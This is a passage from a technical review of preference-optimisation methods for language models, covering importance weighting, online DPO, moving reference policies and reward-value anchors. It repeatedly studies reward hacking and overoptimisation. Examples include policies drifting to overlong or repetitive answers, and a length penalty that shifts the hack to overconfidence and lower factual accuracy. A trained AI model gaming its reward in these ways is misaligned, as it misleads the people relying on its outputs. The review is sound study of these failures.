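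However, the estimate can be extremely noisy because a response's ratio is a product over its tokens. If training makes each of 100 tokens 5% more probable, the ratio is about 130, and a pair of two such responses has a weight of about 17,000. One pair could then outweigh thousands of others. The variance of the weight is $(C^\pi)^2 - 1$, where $C^\pi$ is the concentrability coefficient with the reference policy as the data source, so the correction is least reliable when coverage is worst.

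Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap the weight. The cap makes the correction inexact, because pairs that the policy now strongly favours count for less than they should, but it prevents any single pair from dominating. A low cap also keeps the policy from moving far. The best setting in their tests capped the weight at about 2.7 and reached a win rate of about 92% on TL;DR.

The cap limits only large weights, so small ones can still shrink towards zero. In the three-response example, the weight of the one comparison is 0.36 for the steady policy and 0.006 for the drifted one, so further training would hardly change the drifted policy. Nguyen and colleagues saw this on a larger scale. The average ratio fell during training, and fewer pairs contributed to each update. They describe the effect as a kind of early stopping that needs no evaluation data.

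The weights only stop the old comparisons from causing further drift in the policy. They don't show which uncompared responses are good, and they don't reverse drift that has already happened.

This was enough to prevent the usual decline in their summarisation runs. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on TL;DR for two epochs and used a gold reward model to supply the labels and judge the results. With weak regularisation ($\beta = 0.01$), DPO, DPO with a supervised loss and DPO with a length penalty peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse. The importance-weighted version kept improving or levelled off, and its KL divergence settled at about 30. Chi-PO, which has a stronger penalty, also avoided the decline. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weighted method moved further from the reference policy than the others but also reached a higher win rate, so it wasn't simply the most conservative method.

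Results on other data were less uniform. For the dialogue data, GPT-4 compared answers with the dataset's chosen responses, and the remaining columns show benchmarks after training on UltraFeedback:

| | Dialogue win rate | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| DPO with supervised loss | 66.5% | 5.77% | 5.29 |
| DPO with length penalty | 58.0% | 3.71% | 5.24 |
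| Chi-PO | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| Importance-weighted DPO | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

UltraFeedback's responses came from other models, so dividing by the reference policy's probability doesn't give the correct weight, though the method may not need the correct one. Weighted preference optimisation, an earlier technique from Zhou and colleagues, multiplies the loss by the policy's own probability and omits the denominator. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this would be an exact correction only if the starting policy made every response equally likely. Weighted preference optimisation still consistently improved on DPO in that paper's experiments. Both results fit the idea that much of the benefit comes from ignoring pairs the policy would no longer write.

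### Collecting new comparisons

The remaining option is to collect human preferences on the current policy's responses. Online DPO does this by repeating the cycle of iterative DPO, with the current policy generating both responses in every new pair.

When the responses to compare are sampled from the policy, the responses it has drifted towards are sampled more often. The drifted policy writes C 90% of the time, so about 18% of its sampled pairs would compare C with A or B. If judges prefer A to C, comparisons between the two give the drifted policy a high loss, and training reduces the drift. A bad response that the policy almost never writes would stay uncompared but would do little harm.

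Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, work out how much this can save. Their target is the optimal policy for the true reward with a KL penalty. They describe responses by a list of features and measure coverage by how much the sampled responses vary along each feature, relative to the target policy's responses. A feature that varies under the target policy but hardly varies in the data is hard to learn about. If the first batch is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the target, so its samples cover the target better and the next batch is more informative.

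With $C$ for the worst coverage coefficient within the starting distance of the target, their bounds for reaching an error $\varepsilon$ are

$$\text{offline: about } \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ comparisons}, \qquad \text{online: about } C\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many comparisons offline, but only about $2.3\,C$ additional comparisons online. The offline figure is a worst-case lower bound, so changing the loss can't improve on it in the worst case without new pairs. The online figure can't hold for arbitrarily small errors, because noisy labels leave some error even with perfect coverage.

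The theory also assumes that the annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward and, in its main form, that the policy can represent the target. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, on-policy DPO beat its offline counterpart and improved steadily from round to round. On-policy distillation did too. It scores the current policy's samples with a reward model and trains the policy to match the differences between the scores. Scores carry more information than a noisy choice between two responses, so the theory predicts faster learning when the scores are accurate. Kim and colleagues also propose choosing some pairs before training to cover every feature well. In their linear model, two rounds are then enough, however poor the starting policy's coverage is.

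New human labels are expensive, so most online methods use an AI annotator or a reward model. The policy then trains repeatedly on one annotator's judgements. Kim and colleagues warn that it can overfit to them, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' runs with corrupted labels. Nguyen and colleagues cite experiments by Tang and colleagues in which both online and offline methods overoptimised, though the online ones did so less. Differences in data coverage and quality didn't convincingly explain that gap, which suggests that better coverage isn't the only reason fresh samples help.

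More comparisons also can't make up for a model that can't represent the right policy. The outcome then depends on how often each pair appears, as in the example from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. In online DPO, those frequencies change with every policy update.

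## Fixed and moving reference policies

Online methods collect new comparisons as the policy changes, but most still measure implicit reward against a reference model frozen before training began. Researchers disagree about whether the reference model should stay frozen.

A frozen reference policy is useful because developers have already tested the starting model and know it writes fluent text. A single divergence from it measures all the drift since training began. Freezing also saves computation, because developers can calculate the reference policy's log-probabilities once and store them.

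Critics make two complaints about fixed reference policies. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *AlphaDPO* that static reference models degrade as the policy updates. The frozen model doesn't change, but after long training its probabilities reveal little about the text the policy now writes. Yuan, Yu and colleagues argue in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* that the reference policy can be wrong about some pairs from the start.

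### What moving the reference does to the penalty

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update the reference policy throughout training. They apply this to DPO, IPO and KTO, and call the resulting methods TR-DPO, TR-IPO and TR-KTO, where TR stands for "trust region". An update can replace the reference policy with the current policy at intervals, or blend a little of the current policy into it at every step. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute overoptimisation to the trained policy deviating too far from the reference policy, and report that their methods mitigate it.

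That result is surprising, because moving the reference policy weakens the penalty on total drift. Suppose each round of training reaches the optimum of the penalised objective and the result becomes the next reference policy. Each round then multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalises them, so after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

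After $k$ complete rounds with a moving reference, the target is the optimal policy for a frozen reference and a coefficient of $\beta/k$. Ten complete rounds at $\beta = 0.05$ therefore have the same target as one round at $\beta = 0.005$, the setting at which DPO's win rate collapsed in the chi-PO experiment.

Updating the reference policy after each round also removes the limit that a finite target places on the total margin. If nine judges in ten prefer A to B, DPO at $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds of A over B by nine relative to the reference policy. A second round on the same votes, with the new policy as the reference, raises the total factor to 81, and a third raises it to 729. The policy then favours A far more strongly than the judges' votes support.

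Updating the reference policy can keep raising the probability of responses that were never compared. In the one-number model, learning to prefer "No" to "Never" also makes "Yes" more likely. With a frozen reference policy, IPO stops when "Yes" has a probability of 46%. If each later round of IPO uses the previous round's policy as its reference, that probability reaches 73% after the second round and 96% after the fourth.

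Real training rarely reaches the optimum between updates, so the drift will usually be slower than in these calculations. Gradual blending also slows the drift but doesn't limit how far it eventually goes. A moving reference could still improve the path that training takes, giving better text at the same distance from the starting model. Testing this requires plotting quality against divergence from the starting model, because divergence from the moving reference is small almost by construction.

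The argument for updating the reference policy is stronger when the preference data are updated too. Chi-PO's guarantee, for example, assumes that the reference policy generated the compared responses. This assumption still holds if the current policy generates new responses and also becomes the new reference. With a fixed dataset, each update moves the reference further from the source of the data, so penalising distance from the reference does less to keep the trained policy where the comparisons are informative.

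### Anchored DPO

Wang (2025), in *ADPO*, separates the choice of reference policy from the rest of the loss, which makes it possible to compare frozen and moving ones directly. ADPO (anchored direct preference optimisation) works with a group of responses to one prompt, not necessarily two. It starts from a target distribution $q$ over the group, which gives better responses a larger share. The target can come from pairwise votes, a ranking, numerical rewards or another model. The policy then has to match the target through its log ratios:

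$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ADPO}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \tilde p_\theta\big), \qquad \tilde p_\theta(y_i) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}, \qquad u_i = \frac{1}{\tau}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}.$$

The sum runs only over the group. Each $u_i$ is an implicit reward with $\beta = 1/\tau$, so a small temperature $\tau$ keeps the policy close to the reference. The loss is lowest when $\tilde p_\theta = q$, so that the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, q^{\tau}$ within the group.

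If the target gives two responses shares of 60% and 30%, the probability of the first relative to the second should rise by a factor of exactly $2^\tau$. A target that gives every response a nonzero share therefore puts a finite limit on every difference in implicit reward, as IPO and reward distillation do.

It sets no limit on their common level. Adding a constant $c$ to every log ratio multiplies every term of the softmax by the same factor, which cancels:

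$$\frac{e^{u_i + c/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j + c/\tau}} = \frac{e^{c/\tau}\, e^{u_i}}{e^{c/\tau}\sum_j e^{u_j}} = \tilde p_\theta(y_i).$$

At $\tau = 1$, log ratios of 0.5, −0.2 and −1.3 give shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. Subtracting 5 from each, to get −4.5, −5.2 and −6.3, leaves the shares unchanged, although all three responses become about 150 times less probable. In the three-response example, ADPO on the group of A and B can't distinguish the steady policy from the drifted one. Normalisation fixes the constant added to the log ratios only when a group contains every possible response.

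Wang presents this invariance as an advantage, because it cancels any bias that is the same for the whole group, such as one annotator's tendency to give high scores. It doesn't cancel length bias, as the paper claims, when the responses in a group differ in length. (Wang separately recommends averaging log-probabilities over tokens for text.)

The paper also derives an "implicit trust region", in which the loss curves upward around the target. The curvature comes from the matrix $\mathrm{Diag}(q) - qq^{\top}$, which gives zero when multiplied by a vector of ones. The loss is therefore flat in the direction in which all the log ratios change by the same amount. Most of the shared shift in hidden states that Li and colleagues found would lie in this direction.

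### ADPO's comparison of frozen and moving anchors

Wang tested the choice on an artificial ranking task. A small network received a vector that stood for the prompt and four vectors that stood for responses, and had to put its probability on the best one. Wang corrupted the training data in four ways. One version of ADPO kept its reference frozen, while another replaced it with the current policy every 5 epochs during an 80-epoch run. The scores are the average share given to the truly best response, for which guessing would score 0.25. The last column shows the gain from using an anchor at all:

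| Corruption | Frozen | Moving | Gain from moving | Gain from having an anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise with outliers | 0.702 | 0.780 | +11.1% | +51.2% |
| Test data unlike training data | 0.706 | 0.698 | −1.1% | +3.5% |
| Deliberately flipped labels | 0.740 | 0.785 | +6.1% | +10.1% |
| Noise with extreme values | 0.709 | 0.759 | +7.0% | +24.0% |

The moving anchor won in three of the four settings. In all four, having an anchor mattered more than whether it moved.

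The comparison between the first two columns is flawed because the score, which is the best response's share under $\tilde p_\theta$, depends on the anchor as well as the policy. Immediately after an anchor update, the policy and its anchor are identical, so the score would be 0.25 however good the policy was. The same policy therefore scores differently with a frozen anchor than with a moving one. The policy's own probability of producing the best response would have been a fairer measure.

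The paper's larger claim, an improvement of 12% to 93% over "standard DPO", is also weaker than it appears, because Wang's version of standard DPO has no reference policy. DPO as Rafailov and colleagues published it has one, and its loss is identical to ADPO's for a group of two with a certain winner. The result therefore shows the value of a reference policy on this task, not an advantage over DPO. The reference policy also benefited from some training on clean data. Wang acknowledges that this may be unfair and reports that ADPO still gained 8% to 15% with a random reference.

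In a second set of experiments, small networks learned to control simulated robots from a larger "teacher" network. These experiments supplied the headline figure of the November 2025 version, a 4- to 49-fold reduction in the KL divergence between student and teacher:

| | HalfCheetah, return | HalfCheetah, KL | Hopper, return | Hopper, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | −309.0 | 30.50 | 36.9 | 16.98 |
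| ADPO, frozen anchor | 279.3 | 10.45 | 177.3 | 7.61 |
| ADPO, moving anchor | 166.8 | 0.62 | 855.6 | 3.97 |

The moving anchor produced both ends of that range. The frozen anchor reduced the divergence only about two- to threefold, yet the paper recommends frozen anchors for learning from a teacher. The frozen anchor did better only on the HalfCheetah return, and that lead is well within the error of the moving anchor's result (±227). The teacher's own return was 8,476.5. The frozen anchor was the student's random starting point, so the experiment doesn't test the value of staying near a trusted model. Divergence from a teacher also doesn't measure drift from a reference policy.

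The networks had between about 8,000 and 260,000 parameters, and Wang says the results need validation on language models. The latest version, from January 2026, includes a test on one, Qwen3-1.7B. Its abstract drops the KL figures and the contrast between frozen and moving anchors, and now leads with a 30.9% gain over GRPO on reasoning tasks. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that scores each sampled answer relative to others for the same prompt. The gain is evidence for Wang's method as a whole, but it doesn't show which kind of anchor is better or whether either reduces reward hacking.

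Wang's proof gives a reason to prefer a fixed reference policy: with small enough steps in the log ratios, the training loss falls steadily towards its minimum. If the reference moves, each update to it changes what the loss measures, so the proof holds only between updates and a developer can't use the training loss to judge progress.

### When the reference policy is wrong about a pair

Yuan and colleagues' objection concerns what they call pessimistic pairs, in which the reference policy prefers the rejected response. DPO's margin is $\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\Delta_\theta$ is the policy's log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same difference under the reference policy. The gradient therefore starts to fade once $\Delta_\theta$ exceeds $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, even if the policy still prefers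 the rejected response.

The example about the South African president is a pair of this kind, with $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} = -34$ before training and $\Delta_\theta = -29$ after it. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO has begun to reduce the pair's weight even though the policy is still about four trillion times as likely to write the rejected answer as the chosen one. If training made the two answers equally likely, the margin would be 3.4 and the weight only 0.03.

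A simple correction is to use the reference policy only when it assigns the preferred answer a higher probability, by replacing $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with $\max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Those pairs keep their ordinary DPO loss. On this pair, the weight would rise to 0.95 and would still be 0.5 when the answers became equally likely, so training would continue to correct the mistake.

However, the correction removes the anchor to the reference policy exactly where the policy must move furthest. Suppose nine in ten judges prefer the Ramaphosa answer. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal log-probability gap between the two answers is about 22 nats from the reference policy's gap under ordinary DPO and about 56 under the correction. Most of the extra movement could come from the rejected response losing probability, which causes displacement.

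A lower probability can also reflect a response's length rather than a mistake. The Ramaphosa answer is longer, and every additional word lowers a response's log-probability. When a reference policy gives a two-word answer a higher probability than a two-sentence one, the gap may not reflect a difference in quality. If the correction compares total log-probabilities, it will treat many pairs as pessimistic only because the chosen response is longer, and train hardest on those. Averaging log-probabilities per token would reduce this problem.

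### Baselines that move with the batch or the prompt

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) keeps the reference policy frozen but measures each implicit reward, $\hat r$, relative to a moving baseline, $z$. It uses a baseline because it scores each response individually, with no second response to compare against. The loss is $1 - \sigma(\hat r - z)$ for a desirable response and $1 - \sigma(z - \hat r)$ for an undesirable one. KTO re-estimates $z$ for each batch from the policy's divergence from the reference, and treats it as a constant when computing the gradient.

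*Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the moving baseline as a safeguard against inflated rewards. The baseline $z$ is the average log ratio of the batch's chosen responses. As these rewards rise, so does $z$, and the difference $\hat r - z$ stays small.

KTO's loss depends only on the difference between the implicit reward and the baseline, so keeping that difference small doesn't keep $\hat r$ small. If every reward in a batch and the baseline all rise by 5, the loss stays the same, just as ADPO's does when a whole group shifts. A moving baseline can even add to the rise. With a baseline of 0, a desirable response with an implicit reward of 3 has little further effect on training, because the slope of the sigmoid there is only 0.045. If the baseline also rises to 3, the slope returns to its maximum of 0.25 and training pushes the reward up again.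 In Guo and colleagues' dialogue runs, KTO's responses still more than doubled in length.

A batch-wide baseline also ignores differences between prompts. When the reference policy already answers a prompt well, even an excellent response should have an implicit reward near zero, so a batch-wide baseline can wrongly treat it as a failure.

A baseline for each prompt would address this. Wang, Jia and colleagues propose a utility anchor in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, as part of a framework that relaxes the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions, including its need for paired responses. However, per-prompt baselines are difficult to estimate when the dataset has only one or two responses to each prompt. If the baseline also adapts to the policy, it can offset a rise in all of a prompt's rewards, as KTO's does.

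### Many small permitted steps

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, limits how much a policy gains from moving away from a recent copy of itself. Liu and colleagues bring this device into direct alignment. Their method P2O uses two anchors, the usual frozen reference policy and a snapshot $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, which it takes at the start of each batch. With $\rho = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ for a response's change since the snapshot, DPO's margin becomes

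$$\rho_w\, \hat r_w - \rho_l\, \hat r_l.$$

P2O also computes this expression with both ratios clipped to the interval $[1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon]$ and puts the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values into the logistic loss. It then adds a penalty on the KL divergence from the frozen reference policy. Liu and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.2$, with three gradient steps per snapshot.

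They say that clipping constrains the change at each step but not the total implicit reward, which can grow without bound. A short calculation supports the main point. Suppose the clip works perfectly, so that between snapshots a chosen response can become at most 15% more probable and a rejected one at most 15% less. The next snapshot then becomes the new starting point, and the limits apply afresh:

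| Maximal steps | Chosen response, probability multiplied by | Rejected response, probability multiplied by | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1.2 million | 0.00000009 | 6.0 |

Each step adds $0.2 \times (\log 1.15 - \log 0.85) \approx 0.060$ to the margin. After 83 steps the margin exceeds 5, where a logistic loss has almost no gradient on the pair. One epoch of UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs in batches of 64 would produce about 950 snapshots, one per batch. Each pair would appear in only one batch, but a habit favoured in every batch, such as writing longer answers, could grow at every step.

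"Without bound" is slightly too strong for the chosen response, since its probability can't exceed one. The Ramaphosa answer starts at a log-probability of −40, so its implicit reward can't rise above 8, which it would approach after 286 maximal steps. The margin still has no upper limit, because the rejected response's reward can fall indefinitely.

Liu and colleagues limit cumulative drift with a penalty for diverging from the frozen reference policy, but that penalty is weak for rare responses. Raising the Ramaphosa answer's probability to 1% takes about 253 maximal steps and gives it an implicit reward of 7.1. If the other responses shrink in proportion, the KL divergence rises by only about 0.34, which adds 0.03 to the loss at a penalty weight of 0.1.

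The clip limits even a single step less reliably than the table implies. In PPO, the ratio multiplies a fixed estimate of how good an action was, so the gradient disappears once the clip fixes the ratio. In P2O, the ratio multiplies the implicit reward, which depends on the policy. When the chosen response's ratio passes 1.15, its clipped term is $1.15\,\hat r_w$, and the loss can still fall as $\hat r_w$ rises. Liu and colleagues say that samples beyond the clip contribute no gradient, but that would require a rule missing from the printed loss. The clip also applies only to compared responses, so, like a reward-value anchor, it places almost no direct limit on the policy's other responses.

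P2O's ablations on GPT-2, an old model with about 120 million parameters, are consistent with the clip only partly limiting how far the policy moves. Increasing the number of gradient steps per snapshot from three to five pushed the average KL divergence per token above 60 and made accuracy collapse. The divergence was 0.79 with the full method, 0.92 without the KL penalty, and 60.9 without the clip. But plain DPO, which has no clip, reached only 1.1 in the paper's main comparison. Unclipped P2O multiplies each reward by a ratio that grows as the policy moves, so the ratio probably causes much of the instability that the clip prevents.

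The companion method, PKTO, adds KTO's baseline to control total reward growth. The printed formula has a sign error, because it favours raising the rejected response's reward. With the sign corrected and equal weights on the two responses, its margin is

$$\rho_w(\hat r_w - z) + \rho_l(z - \hat r_l).$$

When both ratios are 1, the baseline $z$ cancels and leaves the ordinary DPO margin. Within the clipping range, the baseline contributes at most $0.3z$, so it can do little to limit the rewards. In the GPT-2 runs on dialogue data, PKTO had the lowest divergence, at 0.41 per token against 0.87 for P2O and 2.76 for KTO, but the formula gives little reason to attribute this to the baseline.

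Each run used 400 pairs for training and 100 for testing, with models of up to 1 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues report that their two methods consistently took the top two places, but on Orca, a set of reasoning problems, DPO was more accurate than P2O with both of the larger models (77% to 63%, and 80% to 73%). With 100 test pairs, the standard error of each accuracy is four to five percentage points, so most of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Accuracy also measures only how well the implicit reward ranks test pairs, and in the Pythia experiments that was a poor guide to the quality of generated text.

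## Whether the anchor itself reduces reward hacking

Papers that propose an anchor usually report better benchmark scores, and those can have many causes. The claim that the anchor itself reduces reward hacking is narrower. It rests on four premises:

1. The policy loses quality by moving probability to bad responses that nobody compared.
2. The implicit reward of those responses is higher than their quality justifies.
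3. The anchor lowers their implicit reward.
4. Lowering it costs little true quality.

If one of these is false, an anchor can still raise a benchmark score, but for some other reason.

### What would support each premise

Almost none of the responses a trained policy writes were compared in training, so it proves little that its bad responses weren't either. It matters more whether the training pairs already favour the bad behaviour, as with padding that annotators rewarded, because an anchor that keeps chosen responses probable will then help preserve it. The repeated meaningless token that Li and colleagues observed is a better example of harmful drift among uncompared responses, because the base models almost never wrote it.

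Responses that a policy has moved towards automatically get a high implicit reward. Averaged over the trained policy's own responses, the implicit reward equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy, which is positive whenever the two policies differ. Showing that the reward is wrongly high therefore requires gold scores for the same responses. Zhang and colleagues found that DPO's implicit reward ranks new responses less accurately than a separate reward model does. This only partly supports the claim that the reward is too high, because an inaccurate reward can also be too low.

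To test whether an anchor lowers the reward of bad responses, the experimenter has to compute implicit rewards for the same responses under the anchored and unanchored policies. The unanchored policy's outputs from late in training are a natural choice. Using each policy's own outputs would only compare the two policies' KL divergences.

Measuring the loss in quality requires gold scores at equal KL divergence, and the indirect evidence is mixed. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO's reward hacking as overlong answers with meaningless repetition, and reports that earlier remedies typically performed worse than DPO. Im and colleagues penalise changes in a pair's total per-token probability, and their method had smaller side effects than DPO. It lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's average on seven knowledge and reasoning tests by 1.0 point, compared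 with 2.8 points for DPO.

### An anchor on the model's own translation

Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, switched an anchor on and off while training GPT-OSS 120B, an open model with 120 billion parameters, to translate from English to Hindi. Their 24,000 comparisons came from an older system. The rejected response was that system's raw translation, and the chosen one was a human correction of it. The newer model often translates better than either, but the corrections still contain useful lessons about style. The loss therefore tends to lower the probability of both responses, and of the rejected one more:

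$$\sigma(\hat r_w) - \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l) + \lambda \max\left(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, and $y_b$ is a translation that the model wrote before training. The last term is the anchor, which is zero as long as $y_b$ is at least as probable as under the reference policy. The full method, StalePO, also adds a token-by-token divergence to each implicit reward.

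Because $y_b$ isn't in the labelled pair, this anchor acts directly on an uncompared response. But it only stops that response from losing probability. In the three-response example, if $y_b$ is C, the anchor term is zero for the drifted policy, even though C has risen from 20% to 90%. The term detects the drift only if $y_b$ is A or B.

The anchor has a wider effect when averaged over many samples. Since $\max(0,z)$ is never less than $z$,

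$$\mathbb{E}_{y_b \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\max\left(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b \mid x)}\right)\right] \ge \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

With enough samples, a small anchor term therefore guarantees that the divergence in Fisch and colleagues' penalty is also small, but that penalty barely constrains rare responses.

An AI judge checked 5,000 test translations for seven kinds of error. The table shows how the pass rates changed from the starting model's, in percentage points. "Accuracy" covers additions, omissions and mistranslations:

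| Loss | Anchor | All seven checks | Accuracy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| DPO | Yes | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Downward loss | No | +0.6 | −1.2 |
| Downward loss | Yes | +7.4 | −6.4 |
| StalePO | Yes | +14.9 | −5.4 |

The anchor made no difference with DPO but a large difference with the downward loss. Removing it from StalePO left every measure near the starting model's level. Raising its weight above $\lambda = 0.5$ added little further gain. Dhaipule and colleagues tuned $\beta$ separately for each method, so the unanchored runs could have used a larger $\beta$ if that had helped. The anchor therefore probably had an effect that a larger $\beta$ could not reproduce.

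It is less clear whether the anchor reduced reward hacking. Without it, the downward loss moved the policy steadily away from the model's own translations. The anchored runs ended with an anchor term about a hundred times smaller, but they minimise that term directly, so this only confirms that the anchor works as designed. The unanchored policy's quality also did not collapse, and its final score was slightly above the starting model's. However, Dhaipule and colleagues selected each method's checkpoint on validation data, which could have hidden a later decline. On these figures, the anchor enabled the policy to learn from the comparisons under the downward loss.

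The anchored runs lost five to six points on accuracy, which is the clearest sign of overreach. Dhaipule and colleagues explain that the model simplified translations where it shouldn't have. It had learned a style that the comparisons favoured and applied it too widely, which resembles a mild form of reward hacking. Professional translators confirmed StalePO's overall gain on 2,000 segments (+13.8 points) and found a smaller loss of accuracy (−3.5), mostly from minor untranslated passages. They didn't assess the unanchored version. Each method also had only one training run, so the differences could partly reflect chance.

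### mDPO's anchor on audio questions

Cosgrove, Grace and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, used mDPO to train Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. In place of mDPO's cropped images, they used silenced recordings. They set the anchor's threshold to zero and $\beta$ to 0.2, then removed each of the three loss terms in turn:

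| Training | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.0% |
| All three terms | 71.4% |
| Without the DPO term | 70.4% |
| Without the audio comparison | 68.9% |
| Without the anchor | 64.0% |

At the start of training, each of the three terms pushes the correct answer's log-probability up with the same weight, $\beta/2$. Removing one therefore removes a third of the upward push, but only removing the anchor lowered performance by more than 2.5 points. The other two terms are differences, so training can also reduce them by lowering the probability of a wrong answer, or of the correct answer to a silenced recording. Training can reduce the anchor term only by making the correct answer to the real recording more probable.

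However, a supervised loss has the same property, and here the anchor is almost identical to one. If the starting model gives the correct letter a probability of 56%, its implicit reward can't exceed $0.2 \log(1/0.56) \approx 0.12$. The weight on the anchor's gradient therefore stays between 0.094 and 0.100 however much the model learns, and the threshold has almost no effect. Cosgrove and colleagues didn't compare the anchor with ordinary supervised training on the correct letters, which might have worked just as well.

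With the anchor on, accuracy ranged from 64.4% at $\beta = 0.05$ to 71.4% at $\beta = 0.2$, so a poor choice of $\beta$ lowered accuracy nearly as much as removing the anchor. The same values of $\beta$ were not tried without the anchor, so the unanchored loss may be able to do better than its reported 64.0%.

An answer in this experiment is also a single letter out of four, so raising the probability of the correct letter lowers the probability of the letters that weren't compared. With long responses, raising the probability of one takes almost none from any particular uncompared response. The experiment gives good evidence that the anchor helps models trained with mDPO answer questions correctly, as it did in the original image experiments, but it doesn't measure reward hacking.

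### The nearest tests with a gold reward

A brief search found no experiment that adds a fixed reward-value anchor to preference training and compares gold rewards at equal KL divergence. The summarisation runs of Nguyen and colleagues come closest, because they relate a gold reward model's evaluations to the KL divergence. DPO with a supervised loss on the chosen responses still overoptimised in those runs at $\beta = 0.01$, even though that loss, like mDPO's anchor, pushes up the probability of the chosen responses, and its push never weakens. Keeping the chosen responses probable was therefore not enough to prevent overoptimisation in that setting.

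Better evidence comes from reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested a method that estimates where the reward model's training data support its scores. The method avoided overoptimisation at larger KL divergences than KL penalties of several strengths did. A constraint based on how well the data support each response can therefore work better than a stronger KL penalty, but a reward-value anchor doesn't measure that support.

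The same paper includes a baseline, CPPO, that keeps the learned reward near a chosen threshold. CPPO did this, but the gold reward kept changing. This is a problem for reward-value anchors because responses of very different quality can have the same learned reward.

### When one fix leads to another hack

Even if an anchor stops one kind of reward hacking, training may produce another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a fixed reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, with four seeds for each setting. The strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had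 left both at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so it would not have revealed the problem.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed under the reference policy, each with a variance of one and with correlation $\rho$. If the learned reward gives them weights $a$ and $b$, the optimal policy with a KL penalty raises average confidence by

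$$\frac{b + \rho a}{\beta}.$$

Removing the reward for length changes confidence by $-\rho a/\beta$. If longer answers contain more hedging, $\rho$ is negative, so confidence rises even though its weight stays the same.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a fixed evaluation set can't detect the problem. They construct four cases with the same learned reward, the same correction and the same evaluation data, but different reference policies. In one case, the correction only improves the policy. In the others, it improves the policy but increases another unwanted trait, increases another trait without improving the policy, or makes the policy worse by overcorrecting. Every score computed from the evaluation set is identical in all four cases, even if the true reward of each response in it is known. An experimenter can tell the cases apart by sampling from the policies trained with and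 without the correction, then measuring true reward and the other traits. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods, and none of the papers describing them reported enough of this evidence.

The argument extends to DPO because every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. The proof covers corrections to a trained policy's implicit reward. A reward-value anchor changes the loss and trains a new policy, so the proof doesn't directly apply, though Lamparth and colleagues expect the same conclusion. The measurements they recommend work in either case. Papers on anchors often show that the chosen responses keep a positive implicit reward, but this is measured on fixed pairs, so it can't rule out a new form of hacking.

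An anchor might seem to escape the objection because it limits the whole implicit reward and not just the part due to one trait. The implicit rewards in Lamparth and colleagues' DPO proof are bounded too, so a bound alone doesn't remove the blind spot. Their bound can be very loose, however, and a tight one does limit the damage. If no response's implicit reward can exceed $c$, then for any set $H$ of bad responses,

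$$\pi_\theta(H \mid x) \le e^{c/\beta}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(H \mid x).$$

With $c = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, no behaviour can become more than 7.4 times as common as it is under the reference policy. A behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of the reference policy's answers therefore stays below 1%. This limit protects against rare and bizarre failures, including those nobody has thought to look for.

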